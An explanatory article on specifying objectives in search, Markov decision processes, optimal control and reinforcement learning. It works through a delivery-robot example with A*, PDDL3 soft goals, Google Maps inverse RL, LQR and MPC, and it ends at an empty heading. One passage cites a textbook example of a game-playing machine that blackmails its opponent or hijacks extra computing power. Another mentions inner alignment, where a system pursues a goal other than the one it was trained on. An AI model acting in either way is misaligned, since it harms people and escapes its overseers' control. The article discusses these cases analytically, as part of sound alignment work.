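# Specifying the objective in search, Markov decision processes, optimal control and reinforcement learning

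## The objective that each method must be given

Search, Markov decision processes, optimal control and reinforcement learning are families of methods for choosing actions when each action changes what can happen next. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes search as perhaps the oldest established area of artificial intelligence, and traces the study of sequential decisions under uncertainty to economics and operations research. Optimal control took its modern form in the 1950s, largely through the work of Lev Pontryagin and Richard Bellman. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour through trial and error, extended the same kind of calculation from problems with up to a million states to games such as Go, which has 10¹⁷⁰ positions.

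All four methods need an objective before they can start. The objective is the function that the method minimises (a cost) or maximises (a reward or utility), along with its time horizon, any discounting of later amounts, and its constraints. The designer is the person or group who has to write it. In all these fields, "optimal" means optimal relative to the designer's objective.

A delivery robot, for example, might carry parcels from a loading dock to an office on the far side of a building, and it should cross quickly without endangering anyone. The lobby route takes 40 seconds and is full of people, while the service corridor takes 70 seconds and is empty. (These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.) Speed and safety conflict here as they do on the road, where a car built for extreme safety drives too slowly. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We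 Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, remarked that anyone asked what an autonomous car should do will answer "collision avoidance", but that this is only one of many preferences.

### Four ways to pose the task

If the map is complete and every move has one certain result, the task is a search problem. The designer draws the building as a graph, with junctions as nodes and stretches of corridor as edges, assigns a cost to each edge and marks the goal. The algorithm finds the sequence of edges with the lowest total cost. If cost is measured in seconds, it returns the lobby route, which takes 40 seconds, over the alternative, which takes 70. The people in the lobby don't affect the result because the edge costs don't account for them.

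In a real lobby somebody may step out in front of the robot, which a Markov decision process (MDP) can allow for but a fixed list of moves cannot. A *state* describes the situation, such as where the robot is and whether a person is in its way, in enough detail that knowing the earlier history would not help predict what follows. An *action* is a choice open to the robot in that state, such as going on or waiting. The *dynamics*, p(s′ | s, a), give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward is a number attached to each such transition. For the delivery robot it might be −1 for every second that passes and −c for every close encounter with a person, with c still to be chosen. A solution is a *policy*, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

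A search problem is a special case of a Markov decision process. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a long overview of the field, obtains a shortest-path problem by making every transition deterministic and giving a reward of −1 for each step until the robot reaches the goal, where the episode ends. The framework can also be extended to the usual case in which a robot's sensors show only part of the state. The policy must then act on a probability distribution over possible states, which makes the problem far harder to solve, but the designer still supplies the reward.

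Optimal control deals with the motion itself: how hard to accelerate, how wide to swing round a corner. The state x is now a list of continuous quantities such as position, heading and speed, the control u is the command to the wheels, and a differential equation describes how x changes under u. The designer writes a total cost of the form

Φ(x(T)) + ∫₀ᵀ L(x(t), u(t)) dt

where Φ, the endpoint cost, depends on where the robot finishes at time T, and L, the running cost, accumulates on the way. L might combine elapsed time with a term that grows as the robot nears a person. Walls and a top speed enter as constraints. Control engineers speak of a plant and a controller where others speak of an environment and an agent, and of costs where others speak of rewards. The sign is the only mathematical difference: to minimise a cost is to maximise its negative.

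Reinforcement learning can be used when nobody can write equations for how people move through the lobby or how the wheels grip a wet floor. The robot, or a simulated copy of it, tries actions and records the state, action, reward and next state each time. Some algorithms use these records to estimate how good each action is, others adjust the policy directly, and others learn a model of the dynamics and then plan with it.

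| The robot's task posed as | The designer supplies | The algorithm computes | The algorithm returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | A map, a start, a goal and a cost for each move | The lowest total cost from start to goal | A route: a fixed sequence of moves |
| Markov decision process | States, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor or horizon | The best achievable value of each state | A policy covering every state |
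| Optimal control | Equations of motion, running and endpoint costs, constraints and a horizon | The control signal with the lowest total cost | A trajectory of motor commands, or a feedback rule |
| Reinforcement learning | An environment or simulator to act in, a reward function and a discount factor | Estimates of value, or improvements to a policy, from recorded transitions | A learned policy, usually an approximate one |

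In the first three rows, the designer supplies both the dynamics and the objective. In the last row, experience replaces the dynamics, but the designer must still supply the objective.

The usual formalism makes it easy to overlook that someone must specify the reward, because it shows the reward arriving from the environment along with the next state. A real environment, such as a building, doesn't produce rewards, so someone has to write code for the robot that turns sensor readings into a number, and decide which readings count and for how much.

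### Return, value and the Bellman equation

To compare policies one needs a single score for a whole course of events. That score is the *return*, the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from starting in that state and following that policy.

The discount factor is part of the objective, as the reward is, and Murphy leaves both to the designer. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so reaching it sooner is slightly better. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Murphy gives the example of a row of cells with a reward at one end. At γ = 1, an agent in the middle cell has no reason to move towards the reward rather than away from it, since it can get there eventually either way, whereas at γ = 0.9 the shortest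 path is best. Setting γ = 1 − 1/T gives a horizon of roughly T steps, so γ = 0.95 gives about 20 steps, or two seconds if each step lasts a tenth of a second. For a delivery robot with these settings, the reward for a delivery 40 seconds away would count for about a billionth of its undiscounted value.

Write V∗(s) for the highest value that any policy can achieve from state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

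V∗(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, averaged over the states it might lead to. The bracket adds that reward to the discounted value of the next state, and the best action maximizes this total. A policy that picks the best action in every state is optimal.

The robot's choice at the dock is small enough to work through. Let each action stand for a whole crossing, let the chance of a close encounter in the lobby be 0.1, and set γ = 1, since the task soon ends. The lobby route then has an expected reward of −40 − 0.1c and the service corridor has −70. Nothing follows delivery, so

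V∗(dock) = max(−40 − 0.1c, −70)

The lobby scores −50 when c is 100, which makes it the better route. Its score falls to −140 when c is 1,000, and the service corridor is then better. The two routes tie at c = 300. A designer who sets c to 100 is treating one close encounter as being as bad as 100 seconds of delay, even if unintentionally.

The equation takes the reward as given and has a solution for either figure. Value iteration, a standard way to find V∗, starts from an arbitrary guess, uses it to compute the right-hand side of the equation, takes the result as the next guess and repeats. When γ is below 1, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge. They would converge even if the reward function were not sensible, for example if it gave the robot a positive reward for collisions.

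Learning from experience changes nothing in this respect. Q-learning, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each transition it applies a correction:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The step size η controls how far the estimate moves, and the bracket measures the gap between the old estimate and the newer evidence. The correction changes Q but not r. Neither algorithm compares the reward with the *intended objective*, meaning what the designer wants, whether or not it is written down, because that objective does not appear in the calculation.

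### Russell's standard model

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls this arrangement the "standard model" of AI, in which people define the objectives and the machine does the rest. A machine counts as intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. He traces the idea to Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and take the end as settled. Antoine Arnauld added the idea of maximising expected value in the seventeenth century, and Daniel Bernoulli added utility in the eighteenth. In the twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be viewed as maximising the expected value of some utility function. One of these axioms is transitivity, which requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Their theorem establishes that such a function exists,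 but it doesn't help anyone write one for a robot in a lobby.

Russell points out that other fields share this approach with AI. Control theorists minimise cost functions, operations researchers maximise rewards, statisticians minimise an expected loss, and economists maximise the utility of individuals or the welfare of groups. But he thinks the approach will become untenable as AI systems move into the real world, where he sees very little chance of stating objectives completely and correctly. He would replace it with machines that remain uncertain about the objective.

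It is less clear that anybody holds the standard model as a view. *Human Compatible* (2020), a review of Russell's book of the same name on the blog Bayesian Investor, questioned how standard the model was and found few people defending it against Russell's criticism. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that AI researchers don't claim that one should write down an objective that captures human goals with certainty. He still thought "standard" was a fair word, because nearly all the algorithms that the field produces assume some specification of the goal. In his account, this is simply how people do AI research, and nobody deliberately decided to work that way. The one exception he knew of was human-robot interaction, which had already run into the difficulty of writing objectives down. Shah's slides, *The Problem of AI Alignment*, go through the pattern field by field: given goal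 states, find a path; given a reward function, find a policy that maximises expected reward; given a cost function, find a plan that minimises it.

Shah's description seems more accurate, and it changes the target of the criticism. A fixed objective is hard to fault as a convention for posing research problems, since two route planners can be compared only on the same map with the same costs. The difficulty begins when an algorithm developed under that convention is used in a building where nobody has specified the costs and somebody has to make them up. Russell's objection applies to that step, whether or not anyone believes in the convention.

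Not every program that acts fits the standard model. *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* points out that an algorithm can select actions without rating their consequences by an explicit function. A robot that follows a painted line and halts whenever something comes within a metre would be an example. Its designer still traded speed against safety when placing the line and choosing the stopping distance, but the program has no objective to inspect.

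### A wrong objective, a wrong model, or a poor optimiser

In the dock example, the robot may drive through the crowd because the reward is misspecified, because the reward is correct but hard to optimise, or because there is an error in the dynamics. Murphy distinguishes the first two causes.

Suppose the people responsible for the building would accept 1,000 seconds of delay to prevent one close encounter, but the designer has typed 100. The calculation sends the robot through the lobby, which is the best route under the stated objective. This is *misspecification*, a difference between the stated and the intended objective that changes which behaviour counts as best. If the designer had typed 500, the figure would still have been half what it should be, but this would not count as misspecification, because the robot would have taken the service corridor as intended and nobody would have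 been worse off. Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives a more extreme example, a machine whose sole objective is to win a game. It might blackmail its opponent or hijack additional computing power, and the textbook treats such behaviour as a logical consequence of the objective rather than as a malfunction.

Now suppose c = 200 is exactly what everyone wants. The robot's model gives a 0.1 chance of an encounter, so the lobby scores −60 and is the better route. If the true chance at lunchtime is 0.5, the lobby's correct score is −140, and the robot takes it because the model is wrong.

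In the remaining case, both c = 1,000 and the probability of 0.1 are right and the service corridor is better by 70 points, but the computation still returns the lobby. With only two options this would take a programming error, but in large problems it is common. Policy gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust a policy in the direction that raises its return, are only guaranteed to reach a local optimum. Q-learning may fail to converge when it has to approximate its values. When the reward is zero almost everywhere, a learner can go a long time without feedback.

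The three cases look the same to someone watching in the lobby. To tell them apart, one can use the stated objective to score the route that people wanted, the service corridor. If the corridor scores better than the lobby even in the model, the optimiser missed it. If it scores worse in the model but better on measurements from the real building, the model is wrong. If it scores worse on both, the objective ranks the wrong route first. More computation or a better algorithm helps a poor optimiser, and observation helps a poor model. A week of counting encounters in the lobby would correct the 0.1, but counting cannot show what c should be.

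Errors in the objective and the model can also hide each other, so correcting only one can make the robot behave worse. Suppose c is 100, which is far too low, and the model's probability of an encounter is 0.5, which is far too high. The lobby then scores −90, and the robot correctly takes the service corridor. If someone measures the true rate and corrects the model to 0.1, the lobby's score rises to −50 and the robot starts driving through the crowd, because c is still too low.

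The division is weakest for policies that are trained neural networks, which may contain no separate objective or model to examine. In a newsletter on *Human Compatible*, Rohin Shah objected that the book gives the impression that the right objective would be enough, at least for one person and one robot. He expected other problems to remain, including inner alignment, where a system learns to pursue something other than the objective it was trained on. This could happen even if the reward were written perfectly. It resembles poor optimisation, except that the policy may score well throughout training and depart from the objective only in situations that training did not cover.

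## Costs and goals in a search problem

Of the four methods, search makes the objective easiest to inspect, because the designer writes all of it in the goal test and the action costs. The delivery robot's search problem has five parts: an *initial state* (the robot at the loading dock with a parcel), the *actions* available in each state, a *transition model* that gives the one state each action leads to, a *goal test* that identifies the successful states (any with the parcel in the office), and the *action costs*. The first three parts describe the building.

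Suppose the lobby is busier than before. Crossing it now takes 60 seconds and brings the robot within a metre of five people, while the service corridor takes 90 seconds and involves no close passes. These five passes are certain, unlike the chance encounters of the earlier example. The designer sets

cost = seconds + w × close passes

where w is the number of seconds of delay that one close pass is worth.

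### How A* finds a least-cost path

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced the algorithm A*, which keeps two numbers for each node n that it reaches. The first, g(n), is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to n. The second, h(n), is the *heuristic*, an estimate of the cost still to come. Their sum, f(n) = g(n) + h(n), estimates the cost of the best complete path through n. The algorithm runs as follows:

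1. Put the start node on a list of open nodes.
2. Take the open node with the lowest f.
3. If it passes the goal test, stop and return the path that led to it.
4. Otherwise expand it: close the node, generate its successors, compute f for each and add them to the list. If this gives a cheaper path to a node already reached, record the cheaper path. Go back to step 2.

We can apply this to the robot's choice by splitting each route at its midpoint. Each half of the lobby route takes 30 seconds, with two close passes in the first half and three in the second. Each half of the corridor route takes 45 seconds. We define h as the straight-line distance to the office divided by the robot's top speed. This is 25 seconds from the middle of the lobby and 30 seconds from the middle of the corridor.

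With w = 2, mid-lobby has f = 34 + 25 = 59 and mid-corridor has f = 45 + 30 = 75. A* expands mid-lobby and reaches the office at a cost of 70. Since 70 is below 75, A* takes the office off the list next and returns the lobby route without exploring the rest of the corridor. With w = 8, mid-lobby has f = 46 + 25 = 71, so A* still expands it first, but the path to the office now costs 100. Mid-corridor, at 75, then has the lowest f. A* expands it, finds a path to the office that costs 90, and returns the service corridor route.

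A heuristic is *admissible* if it never exceeds the true remaining cost, and with an admissible heuristic A* always returns a least-cost path. If A* were about to stop with a path that costs more than the best one, some node on the best path would still be open, with the correct g. Because h never overestimates, that node's f would be at most the cost of the best path, which is lower than the f of the goal node A* was about to take. Step 2 would therefore have taken the open node first.

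The proof also requires every action to cost at least some fixed positive amount. A designer can't reward the robot for a move by giving that move a negative cost. If a loop had a negative total cost, every extra lap would lower the path cost, and there would be no lowest-cost path.

### A wrong heuristic and a wrong cost

If h is too low, A* expands more nodes but returns an equally good path. If h is zero everywhere, A* becomes Dijkstra's algorithm, which expands nodes in order of their cost from the start. The straight-line heuristic stays admissible for every w ≥ 0 because close passes can only add to the cost, but it guides the search less well as w grows.

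If h is too high, the search is no longer guaranteed to find the lowest-cost path. Hart and colleagues thought this could be a reasonable trade when computing effort matters more than a perfect path. If h never exceeds the true remaining cost by more than 10%, the same argument shows that the path found costs at most 10% more than the lowest-cost one. When the map is small enough to search again with h set to zero, finding a lower-cost path on the second run shows that h was too high.

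An error in the action costs can change which path counts as best. The lobby route costs 60 + 5w seconds and the corridor costs 90, so the lobby is better only if w is below 6 seconds per pass. If w should be 8 but the designer enters 2, A* returns the lobby route, which costs 10 seconds more than the corridor when w is 8. A better heuristic would only find that route faster, and searching again with h = 0 wouldn't expose the mistake because both runs would use the same w.

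The threshold of 6 is the 30 seconds saved divided by the five extra passes, so it applies only to this pair of routes. For the same five passes, the choice flips at 2 on a delivery where the lobby saves 10 seconds, and at 12 where it saves a minute. A robot that serves the whole building uses one w for all of these deliveries, and a trial run from the dock can show only whether w is above or below 6.

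Hart and colleagues put the choice of costs outside the scope of their paper, but said that an investigator's first responsibility is to make sure the model represents the problem adequately. They gave the example of people who favoured algorithms that spread outwards one step at a time because these reach the goal first by the path with the fewest steps. They thought this argument reflected an imprecise formulation of the problem, since it treated the number of steps as the quantity to minimise when the steps had different costs.

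### What the goal test leaves out

The goal test returns only yes or no. Suppose two plans both deliver the parcel along the corridor in 90 seconds, but one leaves a fire door shut and the other leaves it propped open. They tie, and A* may return either. If shutting the door adds three seconds, the plan that leaves it open is strictly better.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, observed that, in general, an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment may implicitly express indifference to everything else. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, applied this idea to planning by defining a side effect as any change a plan makes to the state that the goal did not prescribe. One remedy is to choose the plan that changes the fewest facts. But a simple count treats a broken vase and a moved chair as equally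 important, and correcting this requires weighting the changes.

Their other proposal is to count the goals that a plan prevents other agents from reaching. In their example, a robot truck leaks oil on every square it crosses on its way to a factory, and animals can't enter an oily square. The direct route cuts a beaver and a raccoon off from all three places they might want to reach. If the truck stops to clean up to three squares, it cuts them off from only one. Someone still has to list the goals worth protecting and weight them, for instance by the probability that another agent will pursue each one.

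Costs and goals can refer only to facts that the state includes. If the robot's map has no variable for the fire door, no cost or goal can mention it. Klassen and colleagues suggest that this is one reason classical planning, in which people usually build the model by hand for one task, has paid little attention to side effects. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) argues that incomplete goals may become an important issue for future planners.

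### Soft goals and their weights

A designer who notices the fire door could add "door shut" to the goal test, but the robot would then have no valid plan when the door is stuck. A *soft goal* avoids this because a plan that misses it is still valid but incurs a penalty.

Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, added soft goals to the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard language of the international planning competitions. The designer labels a condition as a preference and gives it a name. It can concern the final state ("the door is shut") or the whole course of the plan, through operators such as "always", "at most once" and "within" a time limit. An expression called *is-violated* counts the failures under each name, and the designer multiplies each count by a weight and adds the results to the plan's cost. For the robot this might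 give

seconds + w × close passes + d × doors left open

with d as a second exchange rate to choose.

A plan's cost depends on how a preference is worded as well as on its weight. In Gerevini and Long's example, tourists should visit Paris. If a single preference says that all of them visit, it counts as one violation however many miss out, whereas a separate preference for each tourist gives one violation per tourist who misses out. Similarly, with w = 10, a single preference that the robot never passes close to anyone gives the lobby a cost of 70, which is lower than the corridor's. Using one preference per person raises the lobby's cost to 110, which is higher than the corridor's.

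In their longest example, trucks buy goods at markets and take them to depots, and the cost formula has 11 weights between 1 and 13. They explain that achieving the goals generally matters more than how the trucks do it, and that keeping certain goods in balance matters most. This accounts for the rough order of the weights, but not for why the largest should be 13 times the smallest.

Gerevini and Long acknowledge that suitable weights can be hard to find. For a preference to outrank fuel use in every case, its weight must exceed the most fuel any plan could use, which the designer may be unable to determine. They offer a formula that converts the plan's duration to a number below 1, so that time only breaks ties. With this formula, the robot would take an hour's detour to avoid one close pass. A hard constraint against close passes would also make it take the detour. Steinmetz et al. (2022),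 in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, studied conditions that must stay false throughout a plan. These conditions need no weights, but if the robot must never come within a metre of anyone and both routes have people in them, it has no valid plan.

Ordinary search can handle soft goals. In *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, Klassen, Muise and McIlraith used an existing translation that converts them into action costs. For each soft goal, the plan must include one of two extra actions before it can end. One costs nothing but is available only if the goal holds, and the other costs as much as the penalty for missing the goal. A* can then find the cheapest plan. The designer is responsible for choosing the penalties, as with w.

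### Learned route costs in Google Maps

Google Maps calculated the cost of a route as predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) replaced this with costs learned from the routes people took. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour.

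The road graph had about 200 million states. Each state was a road segment, and the actions were the permitted turns. The data came from two weeks of de-identified trips by navigation users, with 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation. For each trip, the method finds routes between the same two endpoints that have a low total cost under the current segment costs. It then lowers the cost of the segments the traveller used and raises the cost of the segments on those low-cost routes.

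Every such comparison requires solving a routing problem, which takes a lot of computation at this scale. Near the traveller's route, the team's algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), weighs many alternatives by probability. Beyond a set number of steps, it follows only the lowest-cost path. A horizon of ten steps gave the best accuracy, and training ran 70% faster than with an older method that weighs all the alternatives as far as the destination.

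The main measure was the share of trips where the suggested route exactly matched the traveller's. The team compared several versions in nine metropolitan areas and ran the best one on driving worldwide.

| Source of the route costs | Driving, worldwide | Driving, nine areas | Two-wheelers, nine areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | 38.9% | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% | 42.7% | 44.8% |
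| Learned: linear function of road features | not reported | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Learned: separate adjustment for each segment | not reported | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Learned: neural network plus separate adjustments | 49.6% | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Barnes and colleagues report a relative gain in exact matches over the hand-tuned costs of 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers such as scooters. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023), a company blog post, describes both gains as global, but the two-wheeler result comes from only nine areas. For two-wheelers, the hand-tuned penalties matched slightly fewer trips than travel time alone. Exact matching is strict, since one different turn counts as a miss. The worldwide driving score on a measure of how far the two routes overlap rose more modestly, from 0.69 to 0.72.

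Most of the improvement came from letting the costs vary more finely. With the richest reward model, two older algorithms came within half a percentage point of RHIP on driving, whereas moving from a linear function to separate adjustments added nearly four points. The adjustments also compensated for errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private property because of a gate that is almost never closed, and Google Maps sent drivers on a long detour. The training data showed drivers using the road without trouble, and the learned adjustment cancelled the penalty. This adjustment corrects an error in the model of the road rather than reflecting something drivers value.

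The search changed little. Google computes and stores the learned cost of every segment in advance, then runs a fast graph search on these costs for each request.

People still made many of the decisions. They chose the features that describe a road, such as its surface, speed limit and predicted travel time, and divided the world into regions with separate models. They required every reward to be zero or negative and started training from the old hand-tuned costs. They removed trips with loops, poor GPS data or unusual length, relying on experts who had curated routing databases for at least five years. Even after this cleaning, Barnes and colleagues expected the model to learn some rewards that do not reflect what travellers want.

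Many of the recorded trips presumably followed a route that Google Maps had suggested, so the data partly reflect the old costs. They also record only the travellers' choices. A designer could estimate w in the same way from the routes that human couriers take through the building, but this would give the couriers' exchange rate between delay and close passes, and the people standing in the lobby might want a much higher one.

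## Weights in an optimal control problem

An optimal control problem also needs exchange rates, but they are between squared quantities, about which people have few intuitions. Suppose the delivery robot has reached the office and must stop at a line painted in front of the doorway, because people come out without looking. It is at rest one metre from the line. The designer has to decide how heavily to penalise distance from the line relative to hard acceleration, and the method then produces a rule for driving the motors.

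### The linear quadratic regulator

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is the standard method for such a task. It assumes linear dynamics, ẋ = Ax + Bu, where x now lists the deviations from the desired state. It minimises

∫₀^∞ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

The matrix Q holds the weights on the deviations and R the weights on control effort. When both are diagonal, the integrand is a sum of squares, each multiplied by its own weight. To find the controller, one solves the algebraic Riccati equation for the matrix P:

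AᵀP + PA − PBR⁻¹BᵀP + Q = 0

The best control is u = −Kx, where the gains are K = R⁻¹BᵀP. At every moment the robot multiplies its current deviations by these fixed gains to set the motor commands.

Hespanha, in *LQR/LQG Optimal Control*, proves this by rewriting the cost, for any control that eventually brings x to zero, as

x(0)ᵀP x(0) + ∫₀^∞ (u + Kx)ᵀR(u + Kx) dt

The starting state fixes the first part, so no control can change it. The second part is never negative, and it is zero exactly when u = −Kx. The lowest achievable cost from state x is therefore xᵀPx, which corresponds to V∗ in a Markov decision process.

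The method requires a positive R, a Q that never assigns a negative cost to a deviation, and a control that can stabilize every unstable motion of the system. Those motions must also add to the cost. Otherwise, the cost can stay very small while the state grows without limit.

The textbook chapter *Linear, Quadratic Optimum Control* describes finding the gains once A, B, Q and R are known as numerical analysis rather than design. The designer's problem is choosing Q and R.

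### Stopping at a doorway

Let x be the robot's distance from the line in metres, negative once it has crossed, and let v be the rate at which x changes. The control u is the acceleration. Control engineers call this system a double integrator, because integrating u gives v and integrating v gives x. The designer puts a weight q on position, p on velocity and r on effort:

∫₀^∞ (qx² + pv² + ru²) dt

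If P has a and c on its diagonal and b off it, the Riccati equation reduces to b² = qr, bc = ra and c² = r(2b + p). The gains are b/r and c/r, which gives

K = [ √(q/r), √(2√(q/r) + p/r) ]

A designer who cares only about reaching the line without straining the motors would set p to zero, which makes the second gain √2·(q/r)^(1/4). Murray (2010) works through this case in *Optimization-Based Control* and finds a damping ratio of 0.707. The damping ratio measures how strongly a system resists oscillation. At 1 or above, a robot that starts from rest doesn't cross the line. Here the ratio is the second gain divided by twice the square root of the first, and with p = 0 the weights cancel, leaving 1/√2. The robot therefore overshoots by e^(−π), or about 4.3% of its starting distance, whatever q and r are.

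The table gives the results for a start one metre from the line, with r = 1.

| q | p | Gains | Damping ratio | Overshoot | Time to stay within 5 cm | Peak acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 and 1.41 | 0.707 | 4.3 cm | 2.9 s | 1 m/s² |
| 100 | 0 | 10 and 4.47 | 0.707 | 4.3 cm | 0.9 s | 10 m/s² |
| 1 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 | none | 4.7 s | 1 m/s² |
| 100 | 2 | 10 and 4.69 | 0.74 | 3.1 cm | 1.0 s | 10 m/s² |
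| 100 | 20 | 10 and 6.32 | 1 | none | 1.5 s | 10 m/s² |

No choice of q and r stops the robot from overshooting the line, because the cost has no term for velocity. A designer who sees the robot enter the doorway might well raise q, the weight on being away from the line, but raising it a hundredfold makes the robot arrive about three times as fast and cross the line by the same 4.3 cm. With a velocity term of weight p in the cost, the robot stays behind the line only if p is at least 2√(qr), so a p that is just large enough when q = 1 is too small when q = 100.

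Murray calls a damping ratio of 0.707 a good tradeoff between rise time and overshoot. *Linear, Quadratic Optimum Control* describes the response as free of overshoot, though a standard second-order system with this damping ratio overshoots a step by about 4%. That is close enough to zero for many machines, but on a one-metre move it is about four centimetres, which matters more if the machine is moving through a doorway.

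The velocity term discourages overshoot indirectly, by penalizing speed. With q = 1 and p = 0 the robot never exceeds 0.46 m/s, and perhaps nobody minds that speed. The designer wants to keep the robot from crossing the line, but x² can't express this because it has the same value 4 cm past the line as 4 cm short of it. The penalty on velocity is a *proxy*, a stated objective used in place of the intended one. With q = 1, it increases the time the robot needs to settle within 5 cm from 2.9 to 4.7 seconds.

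### Choosing Q and R

*Linear, Quadratic Optimum Control* says that minimising a quadratic integral "is rarely the true design objective". Designers often can't express the true objective mathematically, and when they can, the resulting problem is usually all but impossible to solve. The quadratic cost is a compromise that a computer can handle, and the chapter says engineers shouldn't feel guilty about using it.

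Engineers often start with Bryson's rule, which sets each weight to the inverse square of the largest acceptable value of its variable. Every term then equals 1 when its variable is at its limit. Hespanha points out that this scaling matters most when the variables have different units and their numerical values differ widely. If the designer accepts a deviation of 1 m, a speed of 0.7 m/s and an acceleration of 1 m/s², the weights are 1, about 2 and 1. These are almost exactly the weights in the third row of the table, so the robot stops without overshooting.

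Bryson's rule worked here partly by luck. A different designer might take "acceptable deviation" to mean the error tolerable at the end, say 5 cm, which makes q = 400. The controller then commands 20 m/s² at the start, twenty times the acceleration limit the designer used to set r. The rule uses the limits to scale the terms but does not enforce them, so the controller can exceed a limit when that reduces the total cost.

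Murray's example of an aircraft that hovers by directing its engine thrust downwards shows a similar problem. He derives weights by treating errors of 1 cm sideways, 10 cm in height and 5° in tilt as equally bad. In simulation, the aircraft moves sideways much faster than with his earlier, simpler weights, but it oscillates slightly and needs large forces. The new weights are zero for all three velocities, which may explain part of the oscillation, as it does in the doorway example.

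Both Murray and Hespanha therefore treat Bryson's rule as a starting point for trial and error. According to *Linear, Quadratic Optimum Control*, the link between weights and behaviour is too complex to predict, so the designer computes the gains for a dozen or more combinations of Q and R, simulates each and keeps the gains whose response comes closest to the design objectives. With standard software this takes a few hours.

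The trial and error can also be automated with an outer program that proposes weights, solves the Riccati equation, simulates and scores the result, and then adjusts the weights by following a gradient or by evolutionary search. But someone must still choose how to score the result. If the score is the time the robot takes to settle within 5 cm of the line, the first row of the table is better than the third (2.9 seconds against 4.7), because its overshoot of 4.3 cm is within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 2 cm, the third row is better (5.8 seconds against 6.0). The engineer no longer has to find q, p and r by hand, but the choice of tolerance now determines whether the robot enters the doorway.

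### Model predictive control

The designer could instead forbid the robot to cross the line. LQR has no way to do this. The course slides ESAT–SCD–SISTA's *State Feedback LQR* note that it can't even force the input to stay within fixed bounds, which model predictive control (MPC) can. An MPC controller measures the current state, plans a sequence of N controls, applies only the first, and then measures and plans again. Each plan minimises

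Σₖ (xₖᵀQxₖ + uₖᵀRuₖ) + x_NᵀZx_N

where k runs from 0 to N − 1, subject to the dynamics and to any limits on the states and controls. The last term, the *terminal cost*, is the plan's endpoint cost.

If every plan enforces x ≥ 0, the designer no longer needs a velocity penalty to keep the robot behind the line. If the plans also limit acceleration, the designer no longer needs r to keep acceleration within the motors' limits. In LQR, by contrast, engineers choose R large enough that the controller doesn't normally command more than the motors can deliver. *Linear, Quadratic Optimum Control* warns that exceeding those limits may make a system unstable even if it looked stable in analysis.

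Hard limits also make other objectives practical. If the objective is only to come to rest at the line in the shortest time, with acceleration limited to 1 m/s², the optimal robot accelerates fully for one second and brakes fully for one second. Murray derives this pattern, known as bang-bang control, for linear systems in general. The robot stops sooner than under the LQR designs with the same peak acceleration, taking two seconds, and it doesn't overshoot. However, it has no braking in reserve if the floor turns out to be wet.

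A hard limit can be violated if the planning horizon is too short. Suppose a robot is moving at 1 m/s towards a line it must not cross, and can brake at 1 m/s², so it needs half a metre to stop. If it plans only half a second ahead, then at 45 cm from the line it can still find a plan that keeps it behind the line for that half-second, but it can no longer stop in time and will cross by at least 5 cm. A *terminal constraint*, which restricts the states in which a plan may end, can prevent this by requiring that the robot still be able to stop before the line.

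The terminal cost can also account for what happens after the horizon. If Z is the Riccati matrix P, then x_NᵀPx_N is the lowest possible cost of everything that follows, provided no limit comes into play later. Without active limits, the short plan then agrees with the infinite-horizon regulator. (For a controller that plans in discrete steps, P must come from the discrete version of the Riccati equation.)

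As in search, a hard limit can leave the robot with no valid plan, for example after somebody bumps it over the line. Engineers therefore treat such a limit like a soft goal, with a penalty that grows with the distance z by which the plan crosses the line. The form of the penalty matters as well as its weight. If each centimetre past the line reduces the robot's other costs by 3 units, a penalty of 4 units per centimetre keeps it behind the line, as the hard limit would, but with a penalty of 2 units per centimetre it crosses. With a penalty of wz², it crosses by 3/(2w) centimetres, so a larger w reduces the crossing but never eliminates it.

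An MPC program puts all these items in one list, although some express what the designer wants and others describe the robot or simplify the computation.

| Item in the program | When it belongs to the objective | When it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost | Always | – |
| Horizon | The task really ends then | It is short to save computing time |
| Terminal cost | It says which final states are better | It estimates costs after the horizon |
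| Hard limit | The parcel is fragile, so acceleration must stay low | The motors can't accelerate harder |
| Penalty on a soft limit | Always | – |

The constraint |u| ≤ 1 can be in the code because the motors can't push any harder or because more force would break the parcel. An engineer who later fits stronger motors can safely raise the limit in the first case, but will break the parcel in the second. Shortening the horizon can also change which behaviour is best, which is easy to overlook because nobody chose the horizon for that purpose.

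### Finding a cost for a given controller

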